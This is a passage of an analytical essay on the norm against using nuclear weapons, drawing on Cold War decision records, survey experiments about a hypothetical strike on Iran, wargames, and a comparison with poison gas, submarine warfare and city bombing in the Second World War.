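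Several senior people were willing to use nuclear weapons. In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs argued that nuclear attacks would be far more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese offensive. In February 1965 Eisenhower, by then retired, advised Johnson to use them if China entered the war, and said that the "gentleman's agreement" of the Korean War should not bind the United States. Tannenwald points out that Eisenhower saw little risk of escalation and never mentioned long-term consequences. As in 1953, he saw the norm as the main obstacle.

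Civilian leaders gave the option much less attention. Rusk, now secretary of state, told colleagues in April 1964 that he had been struck by how strongly Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's anti-communist ruler, opposed nuclear weapons. When someone raised them at a White House meeting that November, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he could not imagine a case for considering them. Bundy thought there might be pressure to consider them, and the group did not resolve the question. The minutes would look roughly like this if leaders dismissed nuclear weapons out of settled habit, but also if they were busy and the question was not yet urgent.

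The main rival explanation is fear of a wider war. In October 1964 George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, warned that fighting China on the ground would bring demands to use nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union could not stay out if the United States used them on China. Tannenwald replies that officials disagreed bitterly about this risk. The Joint Chiefs and Rusk thought it was low, and Rusk was willing to run it. US intelligence analysts thought China and the Soviet Union would probably stay out unless the United States invaded North Vietnam, bombed China or attacked Soviet supply ships.

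Her reply only partly succeeds. Even a small chance of war with two nuclear powers would have given Johnson a good reason to hold back, so he did not need to be sure that Ball was right. (China tested its first bomb that month.) Most of the plans were also for a ground war against Chinese troops, which never happened. Vietnam therefore cannot show what Johnson would have done if an American army had been about to be overrun.

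Restraint can also show up earlier, in the choice of which wars to fight. In 1961 Kennedy decided against sending troops to Laos once he realized that they would be outnumbered and that his commanders would rely on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. An analyst who looks only at wars in progress would miss that decision.

### The Gulf War of 1991

The Gulf War is the case that comes closest to ruling out fear of nuclear retaliation as the reason the United States held back. Tannenwald thinks that by then American leaders took the norm for granted. Critics of Saddam Hussein said that only a barbarian would use nuclear weapons, which made restraint part of being civilized.

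The Gulf War is a weaker test of the norm because the United States had little need for nuclear weapons. It and its allies won the ground war in about four days without them. A country with the world's strongest conventional forces also has an unusually good selfish reason not to make nuclear weapons seem normal, since they are the easiest way for a weaker enemy to catch up. The option was not wholly unthinkable either, as Goddard and Larkin cite the historian Lynn Eden, who notes that there was some debate about nuclear use in 1991.

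The Korean War has the best documents of the three wars, and they mostly show fear of blame. The later wars would be better evidence for habit, but people leave fewer documents when they act out of habit.

### A tradition instead of a taboo

Paul (2010), in *Taboo or tradition?*, sees much merit in Tannenwald's case studies but thinks "taboo" is the wrong word. He argues that people do not discuss breaking a taboo, whereas nuclear states write plans for using their weapons and have considered using them in many crises. He proposes a *tradition of non-use* based on self-interest. In his account, governments deter themselves because they fear that using weapons with such horrifying effects would damage their reputations. Paul thinks this tradition only partly explains the absence of nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states, and that governments could abandon it if their circumstances changed enough.

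Eisenhower's complaints fit Paul's account at least as well as Tannenwald's, because he saw nothing wrong with atomic weapons but expected other people to object. Tannenwald counts that expectation as the effect of a norm too, so the two accounts of Korea differ mainly in what they call it.

They differ more about what would happen under greater pressure. Suppose a nuclear attack would lose a state allies and standing that its leader values at 50. If only reputation restrains him, he will hold back when he values the gains from attacking at 10 and attack when he values them at 100. A leader who thinks the attack is wrong may hold back in both cases.

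Approval from others should also matter more under Paul's account. He cites a 2002 poll in which six in ten Americans accepted a nuclear response if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons on US troops. If a president knew that most voters and allies would support a nuclear attack, and still refused because he thought it was wrong, that would be strong evidence for the taboo. Tannenwald has no such case, because the leaders in all of hers had reason to expect an outcry.

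For a forecast, it is safer to assume that Paul is right about a leader unless there is evidence that the leader has a personal conviction against using the weapon. Restraint then depends on how much the leader would gain from using it and whose opinion he cares about, and an analyst can study both.

### How protecting civilians could justify a nuclear weapon

Goddard and Larkin object that researchers usually treat a norm as a fixed rule that is either strong or weak. In practice, people argue about what a norm covers and use one norm to argue against another. A government that wants to use a forbidden weapon can appeal to self-defense or to the lives that using it would save.

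Drones and precision weapons similarly unsettled the norm against assassination, according to research by Pratt that Goddard and Larkin cite. Once a government could kill one person from the air at little risk to itself, supporters could describe "targeted killing" as self-defense that spared bystanders.

The same argument applies to small, accurate nuclear warheads. In the 1980s American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence for relying on mass slaughter. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that this was a reason to build more precise weapons, which would kill fewer people by accident. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) now calls nuclear weapons the most destructive, inhumane and indiscriminate ever created. Goddard and Larkin worry that such language could backfire, because a government could build a more precise nuclear weapon and claim that it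 does not kill indiscriminately.

The idea that a nuclear strike might be acceptable if it spared civilians is older than the precise weapons. Tannenwald reports that at the April 1964 meeting on Vietnam, the State Department's William Bundy suggested that limited nuclear strikes on supply routes in unpopulated areas might be "a different story". Rusk doubted that they would work. In 2013 the Obama administration told the military to apply the laws protecting civilians to its nuclear plans. This instruction was presumably meant to limit the harm of a nuclear war, but it also implies that some nuclear attacks could be lawful.

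Some advocates of precise weapons also want the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons against states that lack them. Goddard and Larkin do not predict who will win the argument. Wohlstetter's reply can persuade only people whose main objection is to civilian deaths, not those who hold to the taboo.

### How governments received Russia's nuclear threats

Russia's nuclear threats since 2022 have given other governments many occasions to defend the norm. Voice of America counted 135 threats between February 2022 and December 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) argues that most did not deserve to be taken seriously. They were reminders of Russia's strength and of the horror of nuclear war, or gestures made without changing the readiness of its forces. The exception was in late September and early October 2022, when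 Ukraine was advancing and there was evidence that Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of battlefield nuclear weapons.

At the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members condemned specific threats by a nuclear-armed member for the first time, according to the European Leadership Network (2023). But they could not agree on what counts as a nuclear threat. Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had gone further that June and condemned every nuclear threat, explicit or implicit, whatever the circumstances.

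China and India joined Russia's critics in endorsing the 2022 Bali statement of the G20 group of major economies, which called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia is also a member, so the wording shows how widely governments accept the norm in principle, but not what China or India would do if Russia broke it. On Paul's account, their response would matter because Russia has already lost most of its standing in the West and has more to lose with China and India, which still trade with it.

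It is also unclear whether any of these reactions restrained Russia in October 2022, because Russia had other reasons to hold back. NATO might have responded to a nuclear attack, and the military benefit was uncertain. Only Russian records could show how much weight Putin gave to each reason.

When the United States, Britain and France called Russia's threats "irresponsible", ICAN objected that this implies their own nuclear deterrence is responsible, although it too relies on coercion. The norm seems to affect how the United States words its threats. The Carnegie Endowment quotes a lawyer at US Strategic Command who wrote that the United States has always avoided direct nuclear threats because the weapons are so controversial, and instead says that it will consider all options.

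The VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna, examined what NPT members said between 2010 and 2024 about nuclear use and interviewed delegates (VCDNP 2026). Nearly all governments were averse to nuclear use, but they disagreed about what the taboo is. Some saw it as a norm against any use, or even against possession, and others saw it as only the record of non-use since 1945. Their views often depended on whether they relied on nuclear deterrence. Many thought the taboo should cover threats, but they disagreed about what counts as an implicit threat.

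The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is also studying reactions to threats. Its *Nuclear threats are inadmissible* (2026) announced a presentation of the project's preliminary results at the first review conference of the prohibition treaty, which ran from November 30 to December 4. The treaty bans using nuclear weapons and threatening to use them. It has 75 member states, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026), but none of them has nuclear weapons.

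### Signs of erosion before any attack

Growing arsenals are poor evidence that the norm against using nuclear weapons is weakening. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that the number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, and that 42 countries are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defense. But arsenals also grew enormously during the Cold War, when, as Tannenwald argues, the taboo was getting stronger.

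Changes in declared policy are only a little more informative. Paul warned in 2010 that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions for nuclear use to include preventive and pre-emptive attacks, but none of them has carried out such a nuclear attack since.

A change in who has to justify themselves would be more worrying. That burden shifted from the doubters in 1945 to the advocates of nuclear use by the 1960s. If the norm were eroding, officials would begin to propose nuclear options without explaining why conventional weapons would not do. Leaders would explain their restraint by saying that they had no need to attack, as Trump did about Iran, rather than that it would be wrong. His one short answer to a reporter is weak evidence of what he believes, but a run of such answers from several governments would be stronger evidence of erosion.

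Silence from other governments would be another sign that the taboo is weakening. The European Leadership Network thinks loose talk about nuclear weapons had already become normal before 2022 and that Russia made the problem worse. If the next round of threats drew fewer objections, a leader held back only by fear of blame would have less reason to hold back. According to the Carnegie Endowment, exaggeration can also reduce objections, because people who hear every hostile remark called a nuclear threat may stop reacting and then be unprepared for a real one.

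In *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, Woolf (2026) proposes that the nuclear states reissue their past statements about the dangers of unrestrained competition, now that no treaty limits American and Russian forces. They would give up almost nothing by doing so, so a refusal to repeat statements they had once signed would be an early and public warning.

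## Testing the taboo with surveys and wargames

Researchers can't rerun the Korean War to see what Eisenhower would have done if world opinion had accepted atomic weapons, but they can run that kind of test on the public with a *survey experiment*. They write a news story about an imaginary crisis, make versions that differ in one detail, and randomly assign people to read one of them. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from that detail. If one group reads about a nuclear strike and another about a conventional strike that kills just as many people, the difference in their answers shows how much the type of weapon matters to them.

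Small differences mean little unless the groups are large. With 200 people in each group, a gap of less than about ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

### A nuclear attack on al-Qaeda

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013), an early experiment of this kind, asked Americans about a nuclear attack on the terrorist group al-Qaeda. The group had no nuclear weapons, so respondents had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. They were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were more effective than conventional ones at destroying the target.

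If people held a strict taboo, a better chance of destroying the target should barely have mattered to them. Press and his colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. But people who weigh a norm against other things would also respond to military advantage, so the experiment is better evidence against an absolute prohibition than against norms in general.

Opponents of a nuclear attack seemed to object mainly because it would set a precedent that might later lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Tannenwald found little sign of that worry among American leaders in the early 1950s. Surveys make such a worry easier to detect because researchers can ask people for their reasons, though people do not always know or admit the real ones.

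### A war with Iran

The best-known experiment imitates the choice Truman faced in 1945. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked a representative sample of Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. In the account given by Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills as many Americans as died at Pearl Harbor. Congress declares war, Iran refuses to surrender, and 10,000 American troops have died in the invasion. The president can continue toward Tehran or bomb Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrendering.

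In the scenario, continuing the invasion would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, and the strike would kill an estimated 100,000 Iranian civilians. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, the two researchers report that 56 percent preferred a nuclear strike to the ground war. In another group, which read about a conventional strike that would kill as many people, 67 percent preferred the strike.

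The 11-point gap is the survey's most direct measure of the nuclear taboo, because the number of deaths is the same in both cases. It suggests that some Americans object to nuclear weapons as such, but far too few to make a nuclear attack unthinkable. The 67 percent is at least as troubling, because it suggests that the principle of non-combatant immunity did little to restrain people even when the weapons were conventional.

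A third group read that the nuclear strike would kill two million civilians. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that just over 59 percent would approve if the president ordered the strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or two million. More people may approve of the strike than prefer it, since someone who would rather continue the ground war may still support the president's decision to order it. Raising the death toll twentyfold made almost no difference to approval, which Sagan told Stanford News (2017) was the study's most shocking finding.

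Revenge probably explains part of the support. Republicans, older people and supporters of the death penalty were more willing to use nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks quotes respondents who explained their choice by saying that Iranians had celebrated the September 11 attacks, or that Muslims needed to be taught a lesson. These percentages may therefore not apply to a war with an enemy that Americans hate less.

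The pattern extends beyond the United States. For *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. In each country, a majority or nearly a majority would support using nuclear weapons if they were more effective than conventional ones. Support fell when more civilians would die as a side effect. Respondents cared more about their compatriots than about foreigners, which helps explain why some supported a strike and others did not.

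### How many soldiers a nuclear strike would save

Sagan and Valentino's respondents had to weigh the strike against 20,000 American deaths, far more than the United States suffered in Iraq or Afghanistan. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) tests whether support for the strike depends on that number. In fall 2024, 2,957 American adults read a shorter version of the Iran story, with about 200 to 250 people in each group. The expected number of American deaths ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version gave no number, mentioning only political tension and opposition to the war. In most versions, a nuclear strike would prevent all further American deaths.

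| American deaths if the ground war continues | Prefer a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Prefer a strike killing 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| No number given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Support rose steadily between these extremes. More than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike even when it would save only 100 soldiers, accepting at least 1,000 Iranian deaths for each American life. The size of the strike made little difference until expected American losses reached 8,000, when some respondents began to weigh Iranian deaths against American ones. One respondent would accept killing 100,000 Iranians to save 40,000 Americans, but not killing two million.

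People also cared about more than the number of lives saved. A strike that cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 got less support than one that cut them from 8,000 to zero, although both saved 8,000 soldiers. A leader may therefore win more support for a nuclear attack by promising that it will end American deaths than by promising that it will reduce them.

These results are hard to reconcile with an absolute taboo, but half of the participants would not use a nuclear weapon even to save 40,000 of their own soldiers, and about 70 percent of all choices were for the ground war. The experiment cannot show whether those who refused objected to the weapon or to killing civilians, because no version offered a conventional strike on the city. The participants were also paid volunteers, divided almost equally between Democrats and Republicans, so their lower support for a nuclear strike does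 not show that Americans have changed their minds since Sagan and Valentino's survey in 2015.

### Making a smaller strike look acceptable

Later in the same survey, both groups chose again, this time between the ground war, a strike killing 100,000 civilians, and a strike killing two million. The groups now differed only in which strike they had considered first.

| Strike offered at first | Prefer that strike at first | Prefer either strike when offered both |
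|---|---|---|
| 100,000 civilian deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million civilian deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

The people who had first considered killing two million were about eight percentage points more likely to end up choosing a nuclear attack. In that group, 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, which one of them called "kind of like a bargain". If respondents had judged the smaller strike only on its merits, about the same share of both groups should have ended up choosing a nuclear attack.

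Comparison had less effect in the other direction. Total support barely changed when people who had begun with the smaller strike were also offered the larger one. A few switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, as the researchers had predicted, but others switched from the smaller strike to the larger one or to the ground war.

This gives some support to critics of the Pentagon's plan for more limited nuclear options. A president who would refuse to kill millions might accept a smaller strike, especially after seeing the worse plan first. Advisers could create this effect, deliberately or by accident, through the way they present the options. A survey cannot show how strong the effect would be on a president, who would have advisers to argue with and would have thought about nuclear war for more than a few minutes. But it would be easy to guard against, for example by asking advisers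 to compare every nuclear option with a conventional one before comparing nuclear options with each other.

### Reminding people of law and ethics

In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, the political scientists Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) suspected that the design of the Iran survey had caused its alarming result. The scenario left out the laws of war, and respondents had to choose between two options that many might dislike. Carpenter and Montgomery reran the survey with 2,500 Americans and changed the questions for some of them. They report the results in *Americans to Trump*, an article for OpenGlobalRights.

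| How the survey asked | Share choosing the strike |
|---|---|
| A choice between the strike and the ground war | 57% |
| The same choice, after a question about the ethics of attacking civilians | 46% |
| An open question about what the respondent would do as president | 34% |

The forced choice had the largest effect on support. Support fell by 23 points when people could answer in their own words, about twice as much as when they first had to think about ethics. Nearly half of those who answered the open question rejected both options and proposed alternatives that the original survey had no way to record, such as withdrawing, negotiating or bombing only military targets.

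More than a third of Americans might support the strike in a war like the imagined one. On the open question, a third chose the strike and nearly half rejected both options, so no more than about a fifth can have chosen the ground war. Supporters of the strike still clearly outnumbered supporters of the ground war. The open question is probably a better guide early in a war, when a president can still negotiate or withdraw. If those alternatives have failed, the forced choice may be closer to what the public would face.

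The ethics question is a fairer test of whether a norm restrains people, because it changed nothing about the war or the options. It lowered support by 11 points, even though the sample included some people with no objection to attacking civilians. Carpenter and Montgomery also found that only 45 percent of those who knew such attacks are illegal chose the strike, compared with 72 percent of those who did not know. That larger gap is weaker evidence, because knowledge of the law was not randomly assigned. People who know the law may differ in other ways, and some people may decide that an attack is legal because they already want it.

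Another experiment, reported in *Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen 2020), suggests that surveys can themselves change what people believe about the laws of war. According to UMass Amherst, respondents were much more likely to call bombing civilians legal if asked after considering the Iran scenario rather than before. Telling people about earlier survey results could also increase their support for war crimes. If so, headlines that most Americans would use nuclear weapons might weaken the norm the surveys were meant to measure.

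All this evidence concerns the nuclear taboo only indirectly. Carpenter and Montgomery describe the strike in their survey as saturation bombing, which normally means conventional attacks on whole cities. Their results show that respondents give some weight to non-combatant immunity when someone mentions it, but the survey doesn't directly test the taboo.

The two teams also interpret the same numbers differently. After a later survey about North Korea, Sagan and his colleagues wrote of a "shocking willingness" to support killing civilians. Carpenter replied in *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019) that 77 percent had opposed killing them, whether with nuclear or conventional weapons. Both descriptions can be accurate. Opposition from 77 percent would probably make most presidents hesitate, but if the norm were a taboo, we would expect hardly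 anyone to support the killing.

Their practical disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Sagan and Valentino had already proposed research into ways of blunting the public's "disturbing instincts", and reminding people about ethics is one such way. The pair's later work, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, found that attitudes shift with the arguments people meet in press reports. Support for a nuclear attack therefore depends on what people hear in the weeks before the decision, so a survey cannot measure it in advance. In a real war, people would hear demands for revenge as well as reminders about the Geneva Conventions.

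Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictional scenarios have none of the political stakes of a real decision, so they ran an experiment before the 2016 presidential election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. This setting is more realistic, but the answers are harder to interpret because people may be reacting to Trump rather than to nuclear weapons.

### What officials did in wargames

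In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders in an invented crisis, decide what to do, and then deal with the consequences the organizers describe. Unlike people in a forced-choice survey, players can look for alternatives. They also have to argue with each other before they act. If the players are officials, they resemble the people who would make or influence the real decision much more than the general public does.

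The political scientist Reid Pauly studied nuclear wargames that members of the American policy elite played during the Cold War. According to Goddard and Larkin, he found that players worried about retaliation and about getting a reputation for warmongering. Their concern for reputation resembles Eisenhower's private complaints about world opinion during the Korean War. The wargames are useful as separate evidence of this concern, since the minutes of a few meetings might reflect only the views of the people who attended them.

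The games are still unrealistic in that nobody dies. Players may be more reckless than real leaders because their mistakes have no real consequences, or more cautious because no enemy is killing their soldiers and no voters are demanding an end to the war. A player who privately favors a nuclear attack may also not want to propose it in front of colleagues, though a real adviser would feel the same pressure.

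Cold War players also had particular reasons to fear retaliation and blame, so their caution is not direct evidence about officials today. But it is a reason not to assume that leaders think like survey respondents. Goddard and Larkin note that other scholars have called for a sharper distinction between elite and public attitudes.

### From public approval to a leader's decision

Sagan and Valentino concluded that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president who is considering nuclear weapons in a war, according to Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*. This matters much less if the president himself believes that a nuclear attack would be wrong. But suppose he fears only blame, and would gain 50 from an attack and lose 200 if the public turned against him. If he thinks there is an even chance of a backlash, his expected loss is 100, which exceeds the gain,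 so he holds back. If polls persuade him that the chance is only one in ten, his expected loss falls to 20 and he attacks.

Even a president who worries only about blame may worry most about blame from people these surveys did not poll. During the Korean War, the Truman and Eisenhower administrations worried a lot about allies and neutral countries. NSC 68, an influential American policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that more people in Western Europe would doubt it was just. Public approval also removes only one obstacle to nuclear use, and does not give a leader a reason to attack. Most Americans had approved of bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Truman still did not use the bomb in Korea.

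Survey averages are also a limited guide to what one leader would do, because people differ widely. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* scored respondents on punitive attitudes, based on their views about the death penalty, abortion, gun rights, immigration and similar issues. Among Democrats with the lowest scores, 9.9 percent preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. Among people with the highest scores, about 47 percent did, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Overall, 20.6 percent of Democrats and 43.5 percent of Republicans preferred the strike, a gap that came mostly from Republicans having higher scores.

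This suggests that a leader's views on punishment are more useful for forecasting than the leader's party. But answering a survey is very different from ordering a nuclear strike, so the result does not mean that a punitive president would have a 47 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon.

Public opinion is an even less certain guide where leaders face little pressure from voters. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco have surveyed Russians about nuclear use in a war with NATO, but Russian attitudes would restrain Putin only if he feared the public's reaction and could not change it. A ruler who controls the news can describe a nuclear attack as self-defense, say little about the victims, and suppress the ethical objections that lowered support in Carpenter and Montgomery's experiment.

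## Separating the explanations: poison gas, submarines and city bombing

Surveys show what people would approve of in an imaginary war. In real wars, governments often have several reasons to hold back at once, and historians can't easily tell which one mattered. In Vietnam, for example, American leaders could fear both blame and a wider war. Comparing weapons that the same governments had in the same war can help separate these reasons. If two weapons were both useful and both illegal, and a government used only one of them, neither usefulness nor illegality can explain the difference by itself.

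*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994) makes this comparison for Britain and Germany. Between the world wars, governments condemned submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany considered all three militarily important but wanted to keep limits on them, and only the limit on gas lasted.

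| Kind of warfare | The rule in 1939 | What Britain and Germany did |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | A treaty barred submarines from sinking merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of the people aboard. Both countries had reaffirmed it in 1936. | Germany had largely dropped the limit against Britain by October 1939. Britain dropped it in spring 1940. |
| Bombing of civilians | There was no treaty, but the two countries agreed at the start of the war to spare undefended cities. | The agreement held for about nine months. By the end of August 1940 each had bombed the other's capital. |
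| Poison gas | The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned first use, and both countries repeated that promise in 1939. | Neither attacked the other with gas. |

### Usefulness, retaliation and law

Usefulness does not explain this pattern. After tests in December 1939, British officers called gas "a potential weapon of great value". The general in charge of German chemical warfare thought it favored whoever attacked first, because the defender would have to stay constantly ready. The political scientist Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, thinks German gas could have been decisive against the Normandy landings. German submarines, by contrast, could do little at first. Germany had only 26 that could operate in the open ocean, and about a third of those could be on station at once. Their commander, Karl Dönitz, thought he needed 300.

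Fear of retaliation was probably one reason Germany did not use gas. The reference publisher ABC-CLIO says Germany held back mostly because Hitler's advisers were certain that Britain and the United States had gas too. But Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities even though each could retaliate in kind. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of gas should restrain governments more than fear of firebombing or of submarine attacks on civilian shipping. People may have found gas more frightening, but that would still need explaining.

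The strength of the law does not explain which limits lasted longer either. The submarine rule was in a detailed treaty that both countries had renewed three years earlier, yet it collapsed before the limit on bombing, which had no treaty behind it.

### How each service preferred to fight

Legro's own explanation is *organizational culture*, meaning a military service's beliefs about the right way to fight. A service plans for, funds and recommends the methods it believes in. In wartime, political leaders depend on the services for information and ready-to-use plans, so they tend to end up with the options the services prefer.

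German submarine officers saw attacks on trade as their main job, and Dönitz taught them to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity. The Royal Navy built its plans around battleships and looked down on submarines as a weapon for weaker countries. Legro does not think geography explains this attitude. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy's most likely enemy was Japan, which depended heavily on shipping, but the navy never seriously considered a cheap submarine blockade.

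The two air forces also had different priorities. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force after the First World War, thought the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times as important as the physical damage, and he was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him. The German air force mostly prepared to support the army.

Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers remembered it from the First World War as a weapon that brought civilian chemists into military affairs and complicated the battlefield. German generals wanted fast advances, and gas would have clogged their supply lines. The Royal Air Force was more open to gas, but not if gas bombs replaced explosives and incendiaries.

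### How accidents spread or ended

These preferences had their clearest effect on how each side handled accidents. On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Hitler had ordered submarines to obey the treaty because he hoped to avoid conflict with Britain and the United States, and Dönitz had repeated the order that day. The captain claimed that the ship was zigzagging without lights, but both claims were false, and the evening was clear. Britain responded with defensive measures that stretched the treaty, and German submariners then cited those measures when asking for permission to attack freely.

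In December a British submarine, the *Salmon*, had a similar opportunity when it sighted the German liner *Bremen*. The submarine surfaced and ordered the ship to stop, as the law required, but a German plane chased it away. The *Bremen* was in fact serving as a troopship, so the *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk it.

In May 1940 British planes bombed the German town of Mönchengladbach, possibly by mistake. Germany did not retaliate, and Hitler reportedly assumed somebody had lost his head. On August 24, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. The next day Churchill sent about a hundred bombers to Berlin. He may have known the German raid was an accident. In July he had given September 1 as a planning date for bombing Berlin.

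Some incidents with gas were more serious, but both sides tried to keep them from escalating. When Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge in 1939, killing and injuring several Germans, the German army assumed that Poland's high command had not ordered it. The German foreign ministry wanted to use the incident as propaganda, but General Franz Halder prevented this. In December 1943, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. Many people died from the gas, and the Allies tried to cover it up.

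Legro checked four theories against seven cases: the *Athenia*, the *Bremen*, a British submarine that sank another British submarine by mistake, and each country's conduct in the air war and with gas. One theory, based on what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction, is that accidents and escalation are most likely where fighting is complex and information is poor. The security dilemma, in which each side acts out of fear of the other, predicts escalation where striking first gives an advantage. Standard organization theory predicts escalation wherever a military has practiced using the weapon.

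| Theory | Right | Wrong | No clear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security dilemma | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Standard organization theory | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Organizational culture | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score rests on only seven cases, and Legro decided both what each theory predicted and whether it was right. Some of those decisions could have gone differently. For example, he writes that friction should make escalation equally likely in all three submarine cases, but his scoring treats them differently. Even if the friction theory had predicted an accident in all three, it would have got only three of the seven cases right, while always predicting restraint would have got four.

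Price and Tannenwald argue that armies were unprepared for gas partly because law and public opinion opposed it, so the norm may have produced the culture. That is plausible for the British army, which had little money between the wars and could easily neglect a weapon it had promised not to use first. But most of the objections to gas that Legro found were practical. Submarine attacks on merchant ships were also illegal, and German officers prepared for them anyway. The law probably made it easier for armies to neglect a weapon they already disliked.

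Culture also explains which country first broke a limit better than it explains which country followed. Britain, whose navy had no tradition of submarine attacks on trade, began making them in spring 1940, after Germany did. Whether both sides keep to a limit therefore depends mostly on the service keenest to break it. Gas was unusual because neither country had a powerful service that wanted to use it.

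An analyst who studies only the head of government can miss reluctance among military officers. Some historians have suggested that Hitler ordered gas attacks near the end of the war and his officers did not carry them out. If so, they restrained him when he had little left to lose and threats of retaliation would have deterred him least. In Britain, Churchill promised Stalin in 1942 that the Allies would use gas against Germany if Germany used it on the Soviet Union. His military chiefs were alarmed, partly because they could not have checked a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas.

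### How gas came to have a stigma of its own

None of this explains why people put gas in a separate category from shells and flamethrowers. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) tried to explain how the stigma developed, and he and Tannenwald later attributed much of its development to chance.

In 1899 a peace conference in The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had developed such shells, so delegates could agree to the ban without giving up anything they valued. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in Belgium. *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) describes how people later defended such attacks by arguing that the ban did not cover gas from fixed cylinders. Germany also argued that gas was no crueler than blowing soldiers to pieces. But because a ban already existed, even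 gas attacks on soldiers were controversial, whereas other weapons mostly caused outrage when they were used against civilians, the wounded or the shipwrecked.

After the war, chemical companies and supporters of gas warfare in the United States and Britain exaggerated how dangerous gas was, hoping to win tariffs and funding. This backfired because opponents of gas used the same stories to demand a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised banning the use of gas only against cities and other large concentrations of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead pushed through a complete ban on first use. Other delegates accepted it because it seemed to repeat existing law and would not stop them from preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

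The historian Christopher Capozzola told MIT News (2013) that the taboo is much older than this, because people in the ancient world considered poison a treacherous and dishonorable weapon. Price thinks a natural horror of poison explains too little, because veterans of the First World War disagreed about gas. The American Legion, a veterans' organization, called it one of the most humane weapons in 1926. The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart, who had survived a gas attack, also thought it more humane than conventional weapons. The two accounts are compatible, because an old dislike of poison may have made gas an obvious weapon to ban in 1899 without being enough to stop Germany from using it in 1915 or other armies from following.

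Another objection is that governments ban only weapons they do not need. Gas drifts with the wind, soldiers can wear masks, and Price and Tannenwald themselves call it the easiest of the new offensive weapons to defend against. But they point out that officers never agreed it was useless. During the Pacific war, the American general Alden Waitt called it the most promising weapon against Japanese troops in caves, but American soldiers burned them with flamethrowers instead. Price suggests that the United States might have used gas if the war had lasted another year or two, since Truman did not seem to share Roosevelt's personal dislike of it.

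Price's explanation fits the decades after 1945 better than it fits the Second World War. He argues that because armies rarely used gas, it stayed strange and frightening, while people became used to bombing. When US senators debated Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, they remarked that even Hitler had not used gas in battle. (His government did murder people with gas in concentration camps.) But in 1939 there was no long record of non-use, because armies had used gas on a huge scale only twenty-one years earlier.

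### Attacks on people who could not reply in kind

Outside Europe, several governments did use gas. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan began secretly making it in 1929 and used it extensively in China, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. Critics blamed Egypt for alleged chemical attacks in Yemen's civil war between 1963 and 1967 (covered in SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons*, 1971). Iraq gassed Iranian troops in the 1980s, and Syria's government killed hundreds of people with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus in August 2013. In each case, the victims had little or no ability to retaliate with gas when the attacks began.

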